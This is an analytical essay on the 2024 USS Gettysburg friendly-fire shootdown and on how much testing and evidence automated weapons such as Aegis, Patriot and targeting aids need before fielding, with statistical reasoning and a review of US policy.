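In December 2024 the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts were in the Red Sea, fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. On the evening of 21 December (Greenwich time), the Houthis responded earlier than expected to the carrier's first strikes on Yemen. The ships shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to an official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. At about 23:25 the escorting cruiser *Gettysburg* fired a missile at an F/A-18 that was returning to land on the carrier. The two crew members saw the missile turn towards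 them and ejected just before it hit. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The ship's screens marked the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigation, as quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the ship's identification system had failed intermittently in several ways, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes omitting the encrypted ones. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar had problems too.

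The crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they identified the first jet as a cruise missile. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was faulty, so they took a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly.

The captain decided to fire. The investigation called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information available to him, but also found that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions, and its published account does not establish whether a doctrine statement contributed to labelling the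 jet a missile.

An automatic rule meant to prevent such shootings may have failed. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that Aegis automatically challenges a target before any missile launch and will not fire if it gets a valid encrypted reply. He said software faults were delaying some of those replies, along with Link 16 position messages and reports from the electronic-warfare operators. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain. The Navy has since confirmed the general problem. One officer told The War Zone that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting to correct Aegis deficiencies.

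If Eyer is right about the automatic challenge, the rule on *Gettysburg* was sound but its input was missing. A fully automatic ship with the same faulty data might well have fired too, so relying more on the computer probably would not have helped. It could have helped on *Vincennes*, where the recorded data were right and the crew misread them.

People had information that the ship's computer lacked, but it didn't stop the launch. Eyer writes that one of the cruiser's operators had received a valid reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and that somebody on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that after the first report of an engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The missile reaches its target in about one minute, so a veto that slow is of no use.

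### Rules that crews can change

Scharre contrasts the Navy's close human involvement in setting up Aegis with the Army's trust in Patriot's automation. On this view, Aegis is safer because its crews tailor the rules to the mission and rehearse them. The view has considerable merit, because a crew able to adjust the criteria that contributed to the shooting down of the British Tornado could have limited them to the missiles Iraq had. People who have written a rule are also more likely to know when it will fail.

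But the benefit depends on the crew having time to practise with the aircraft and ships around it. In the 45 days before the shooting, *Gettysburg* spent only seven with its strike group, and it took no part in planning that day's attack, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. A strike group official told investigators that the group had needed a joint exercise longer than two days, because it never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. Filipoff warns in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that frequent software updates make it harder for crews to keep their skills current, and that scripted training can hide the decline.

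There is little public evidence about how reliable these crews are. Calfee found so little information on how often air-defence sailors perform a task correctly that he asked experts to help him choose the figures for his simulation. He used 70 percent for a beginner, 80 percent for an experienced sailor and 90 percent for an expert, and subtracted 10 points for tiredness. If a safe decision needs three experts each to get one task right, and their errors are independent, the team succeeds 73 percent of the time when rested (0.9³) and 51 percent when tired (0.8³). The inputs are little better than guesses, but they show how fatigue can quickly weaken a safeguard that depends on several people all doing their jobs correctly.

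Rules changed at sea also bypass much of the formal testing. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how the Navy tests Aegis first in desktop simulations, then at sites on land, and finally on ships at sea. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has said that major software upgrades come every four years. A statement that an officer types in during a deployment has been through none of these test stages. The Navy could not test every possible statement in advance. The invented statement has four numerical limits, and if each could take five values, there would be 625 versions. Two such statements together would have 390,625 combinations, and they might also contradict each other.

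*Combat System Application of Change‐Tolerant Technology* (2008) investigated using a rules engine for automated decisions in two Navy combat systems, so that engineers could change the rules with less effect on the rest of the software. This makes a new rule less likely to break the program, but the rule itself can still be wrong. It would be safer to have testers approve a range for each limit and let crews choose values within it. Before activating a new statement, the crew could also run it on recordings of the past week's friendly flights. In the drone example, that would have revealed the danger to landing jets if the recordings included jets that sent no identification reply.

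Crews cannot allow for faults they do not know about. Nicholas Fronzo, the Navy's Aegis program director at Dahlgren, told Watermolen that his organisation reports any known defects to the fleet so that operators can work around them. But Eyer says the Navy delivered *Gettysburg*'s software with several faults and did not disclose them. Both could be true if Fronzo was describing the policy and Eyer an exception, but the published findings do not settle this. A similar failure occurred aboard the ship, where the watch did not know that the identification system was broken.

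Public information is not enough to judge how well automatic fire works on Aegis ships. The Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the shooting, and more than 30 American warships took part in the wider fighting, so there have been many chances to use it. The Navy publicises its successes, such as the destroyer USS *John Paul Jones* engaging six targets (NDU Press, 2016). But a count of targets hit does not show how many launches were triggered automatically by doctrine statements and how many were ordered by the crew.

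The Navy has good reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knew the limits in a statement could fly just outside them. It could still publish the number of engagements in each mode, the hours ships spent with automatic fire enabled, and the number of times a person vetoed a launch. Those figures would need careful interpretation, because captains probably enable automatic fire mostly when an attack is heavy or no friendly aircraft are nearby. A low rate of mistakes might therefore reflect their caution more than the quality of the rules. Without the figures, nobody outside the Navy can say whether Aegis makes fewer mistakes when it fires automatically than when its captains decide.

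## How much evidence is needed before fielding

The officials who decide whether to field a weapon like Aegis see more evidence than outsiders do, but they still have to judge how much is enough. American policy lists what they must consider but sets no numerical threshold.

### The American directive

The main policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. An officer who chooses where and when to switch a gun to automatic may have exercised enough judgment.

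Before the military fields such a weapon, the directive requires developers to verify and validate its hardware and software, then test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's input. After later software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work. The directive also calls for monitoring in service to detect when the weapon or its surroundings have changed enough to need new tests. It does not make clear whether a doctrine statement that an officer enters at sea counts as such a change.

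The 2012 version of the directive required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) called a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will work, but somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The directive offers limited help with that decision. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while accomplishing the mission, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so numerical limits may exist for particular weapons, but the directive contains none.

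Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. At the second stage, they verify that the testing was in keeping with the possible consequences of a mistake, that programmers can correct bad behaviour quickly, and that operators have the training to understand the weapon's limits. A weapon does not need this senior review if it meets one of four descriptions:

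- It engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- It defends an occupied base, ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attacks, under an operator's supervision, and targets equipment instead of people.
- It defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels under similar supervision, again by targeting equipment.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis probably meet the second description when they fire automatically at missiles. The military has decades of experience with these weapons, which is a sensible reason to exempt them from a review designed for new ones. But the exemption also covers the type of weapon that shot down the Tornado in 2003. The testing requirements still apply to exempt weapons, and to weapons for which the deputy secretary of defense waives the senior review because of an urgent military need.

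The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably would not cover a planning aid like TATR, even though an officer who trusts a bad target list can kill the wrong people.

Outsiders are unlikely to find out what evidence the reviewers accepted. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the risks.

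### The changes of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 requirements may no longer be in force as written.

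The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to test AI rigorously and make sure that people can control it, and these aims could conflict. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Agreed methods would help evaluators compare weapons, though the government may keep the methods secret.

Congress may add its own requirements. A Senate panel has already approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges lawmakers to put limits into the defence bill for 2027.

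The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a June Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. In the doctrine, the military expects a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for clear ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them. It does not remove anyone's duty to test a weapon, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that a person who only monitors a system may miss its errors, so the change makes evidence about the system's accuracy more important.

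Some evidence suggests that practice falls short of policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But a weapon can be monitored only if its designers have made it record the right data, so officials should know early in a project whether anyone will monitor it.

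None of these American policies sets separate standards for written rules and learned models. The directive adds requirements for weapons with "AI capabilities", such as resistance to attempts to fool them, but its glossary does not define AI. NSPM-11 uses a definition from federal law that covers machines making predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so it probably covers expert systems.

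Officials do not always use the term "AI" so broadly. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does this in automatic mode, so the statement can be accurate only if the official did not count rule-based air defences as AI. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the department's terms need an update instead. If that update specified whether rule-based systems count as AI, it would also determine which tests they need.

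### Weapons reviews and the duty to verify a target

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. The protocol sets no error limit or test method, and states do not have to publish the results. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding.

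A weapons review covers a type of weapon and its expected use. Article 57, which requires all feasible precautions, applies to each attack and includes checking the target. A good test record helps with that check but cannot replace it. If a program has been right about 999 buildings out of 1,000, an officer who has a drone overhead and an hour to spare should still look at the next one.

How much verification is feasible depends on the time available. Nobody on a warship can investigate a missile that will arrive in 83 seconds. The crew must do much of the verifying before they switch on automatic fire, by checking that no friendly or civilian aircraft is likely to meet the conditions for firing. The limits on where and when the weapon operates are therefore part of both its engineering and the legal case for using it.

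Britain, which has ratified the protocol, takes a similar approach to the United States. Its 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", and it too gives no maximum error rate.

The United Nations talks have not produced a testing standard either. The expert group that agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in 2026 works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. Its mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. A shared definition would settle which weapons an agreement covers, but not how much testing they need. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons outright, which would make testing irrelevant for any banned weapon.

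### How many tests a claim needs

The policies set no number, so evaluators have to choose a failure rate they can accept and then work out how many tests would support it.

Suppose that a weapon has a probability *p* of wrongly engaging a friendly aircraft each time one flies past. If the flights are independent, the chance of no mistakes in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a weapon that fails once in 1,000 flights, the chance of 3,000 flights without a mistake is:

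0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about one time in 20. If a weapon does pass that test, evaluators can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, a weapon with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* trials without a failure. For small values of *p*, this is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

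| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 410 years |

One failure raises the number of trials evaluators need to support the claim of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,740 in total. If programmers correct the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the earlier trials were of a different program.

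A good weapon can easily fail such a test. One that makes a mistake once in 10,000 flights, ten times better than required, still has a 26 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 flights. Project managers who face another five months of testing will be tempted to explain the mistake away.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, used this kind of reasoning to argue that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability people want from life-critical software. Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli also rejected having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. To claim higher reliability from this method, engineers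 would need to know that the versions rarely fail together, and finding out would take just as much testing.

Their argument does not rule out more modest claims. A test of 3,000 flights is expensive but possible, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be good enough for a weapon that meets few friendly aircraft. That rate would be terrible for Patriot in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a month.

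Combat records rarely contain enough events to give a precise error rate. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in Iraq were false, or 18 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. Those two errors work out to 1 in 20,500 sorties, but they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 170,000. To show that a new version was ten times better than the observed rate, the Army would need about 615,000 sorties without a false engagement, as many as would be flown in 15 more wars of the same size.

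Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes the shootings were independent. In fact, the launcher precaution taken after the first shooting helped cause the second.

### Trials that do not resemble the war

The rule also assumes that the trials are representative, and 3,000 trials may provide much less evidence than they seem to. Running the same inputs through a rule base 3,000 times gives the same answer every time. Recorded flights are better, but suppose they come from 30 aircraft that each flew past 100 times, and that one aircraft in 100 has a permanent transponder fault that would make the ship fire at it. The flights then amount to only 30 trials for this fault, and there is a 74 percent chance that none of the 30 aircraft has it (0.99³⁰).

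Simulation can test a weapon on millions of cases for little money, but the results only show how it performs in the simulator. Suppose 2 percent of real encounters involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a jet with its landing gear down and a delayed identification reply. If the weapon fails in half of those, its real failure rate is at least 1 percent, however many simulated trials it has passed. Comparing the simulator with recordings from real ships might reveal what is missing.

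Random trials estimate how often a fault will appear by chance, but an adaptive enemy does not choose attacks by chance. A combination of speed and height that defeats the weapon in 1 random test out of 10,000 will appear in every attack once the enemy has found it. Directive 3000.09 therefore rightly calls for tests against realistic countermeasures. Evaluators could give a team of opponents the weapon's rules, some decoys and a few months to try to fool it. This would show how hard the weapon is to fool, but it would not produce a failure rate, because nobody knows how much effort a real enemy will make.

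Knowledge from outside the trials can reduce the number needed. Suppose engineers have proved that a ship's rules never fire at a track with a valid friendly reply, and records show that 1 percent of friendly flights give no valid reply. Only those silent flights can end in a false engagement. To show that the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000, evaluators need to show that the ship fires at fewer than 1 in 10 silent flights, which takes 29 clean trials instead of 2,995.

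That greatly reduces the number of trials needed, and rule-based systems are well placed to benefit because engineers can prove things about rules more easily than about a large learned model. But the conclusion now depends heavily on the 1 percent figure. If the ship's own equipment starts losing replies, as it did on the *Gettysburg*, and 10 percent of friendly flights appear silent, the same 29 trials support a limit of only 1 in 100.

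Evaluators can also give credit for experience with an earlier version. If they treat its record as equivalent to 1,000 clean trials, they need only about 2,000 more to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. They choose the amount of credit by judging how similar the two versions and their surroundings are. Patriot's record in tests designed around missile attacks would have justified little credit for operating among many friendly aircraft.

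### Missiles at sea and targets among civilians

How much of this evidence anyone can collect depends on what the weapon is used for. The table compares the evidence evaluators could reasonably ask for in two uses of written rules: firing at missiles that attack a warship, and recommending ground targets where civilians live.

| Evidence | Ship defence against missiles | Ground targets among civilians |
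|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | open sea, known missile types, friendly flights kept outside a set distance | a named area and type of target, with an expiry time on each recommendation |
| Rule checks | search for inputs that lead to firing at a track with a valid friendly reply | search for ways to recommend a target without a recent check for civilians |
| Test cases | recorded friendly flights, and target drones that fly like missiles | staged or past cases in which investigators know who was present |
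| Operator trials | stopping a bad engagement in seconds, with faulty identification equipment | finding rare planted errors with a real staff's time and sources |
| Monitoring | a log of every track that met the firing conditions | investigation of a random sample of recommendations |
| Grounds for withdrawal | identification equipment fails, or a friendly track meets the conditions | the program recommends a protected site, or nobody can check the results any more |

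For the ship, most of this is feasible. The crew can leave automatic fire off and let the computer record which tracks would have triggered it. If 200 friendly flights pass each day, the crew will have 3,000 cases in 15 days, though the problem of repeated aircraft described above still applies. They can usually find out later what each track was, because the pilot lands and the carrier knows who was flying. Missile cases are harder to collect, but a target drone can copy the speed and height of a known missile type fairly well.

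Operator trials at sea are also short enough to repeat. A crew can face dozens of simulated attacks in a week, some with friendly jets and broken equipment. The trial should include long quiet periods, so that it also tests how the crew performs when bored.

On land, an air strike can destroy the evidence of who was in a building. Evaluators could instead have the program recommend targets that no one attacks, then send investigators to check who is there. This is practical in an exercise or in territory that friendly troops control, but these settings may not resemble the places where the military wants to use the program.

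Investigators will also leave some cases unresolved, and it would be a mistake to exclude these from the calculation, because they are probably the hardest. Suppose investigators check 300 recommendations, find 270 correct, and cannot tell who was in the other 30 buildings. If the program was wrong about all 30, its error rate in the sample was 10 percent. Excluding them would leave no known errors, and the rule of 3/*n* would then give an upper limit of about 1 percent.

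Even when investigators know exactly who was in a building, they may disagree about whether an attack would have been proportionate.

The evidence needed also depends on how many decisions the system will make. A ship may fire automatically only a few times in a war. If a program recommends 100 targets a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, it will recommend a wrong target every ten days on average. A standard that seems strict for each target can therefore allow many wrongful attacks in a long campaign, unless the staff catch the errors.

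Evaluators could measure how many wrong recommendations the reviewing officers catch by planting 60 among several thousand good ones. If the officers missed 6, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent. A trial like this would take weeks of staff time, but without one, the claim that human review makes the program safe is untested.

Limits of use are also harder to enforce on land than at sea. A navy can often tell its own pilots to stay away from a ship, but civilians do not know where a targeting program is operating, and they move for their own reasons. A building that was empty when the program recommended it as a target may be full of refugees by evening. Each recommendation therefore needs an expiry time and a new check just before the attack.

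A strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg's report on the targeting doctrine. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automation could help prevent errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and referring anything odd to a person. Such checks are a good use of written rules. A check that can only remove targets or ask for a second look needs less evidence before fielding than a program that proposes targets, because its mistakes mostly delay an attack. It could still do harm if officers relied on it and stopped looking for schools themselves.

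### The cost of waiting

People may die for lack of a weapon while it is being tested. The Pentagon has made this argument about counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using these systems. Lawyers should complete weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues.

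A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, officials must record a delayed or denied request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the work. Many counter-drone systems only detect or jam, and the Pentagon told reporters that the September memo did not change the rules for using any of them in operations.

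Delaying a weapon for more testing can lead to more deaths than the testing prevents. Suppose that drones attack a base twice a month and kill three people each time on average, and that an automatic gun would prevent two-thirds of those deaths. The gun would save four lives a month, so three more months of testing would mean 12 more deaths. If there is a 5 percent chance that the testing would reveal a fault that would otherwise bring down an airliner with 100 people on board, the testing would save five lives on average. On these figures, the base should field the gun now. If the base is next to a busy airport and the chance is 20 percent, the testing would save 20 lives on average, and the base should wait.

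The best reply is that the base could field the gun at once with a person ordering each shot, while it continues to test the automatic mode. If the gun saved three lives a month this way instead of four, three months of further testing would lead to three more deaths instead of 12, and would be worthwhile even at the 5 percent chance. This assumes that the operators would recognise the airliner, which trials with the operators would have to confirm. Interim approvals make sense if they come with restrictions like this one and an end date.

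Sharing test results between services also makes sense, but only as far as the surroundings match. Passing tests at a desert base does not show that a gun can tell a drone from a light aircraft near a flying club. The memo's exception for material changes should cover this if officials count a new location as a material change. They would also make better decisions if they recorded false alarms as carefully as delays, because records of delays alone will always seem to support faster approval.

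The case for speed is weaker for a program that recommends ground targets. Without it, officers go on choosing targets as they do now, so a delay leads to more deaths only if the program would choose better. It might, and some of the lives saved could be civilian. But nobody can know that before comparing its choices with theirs, and that comparison is a large part of the testing that faster fielding would shorten.
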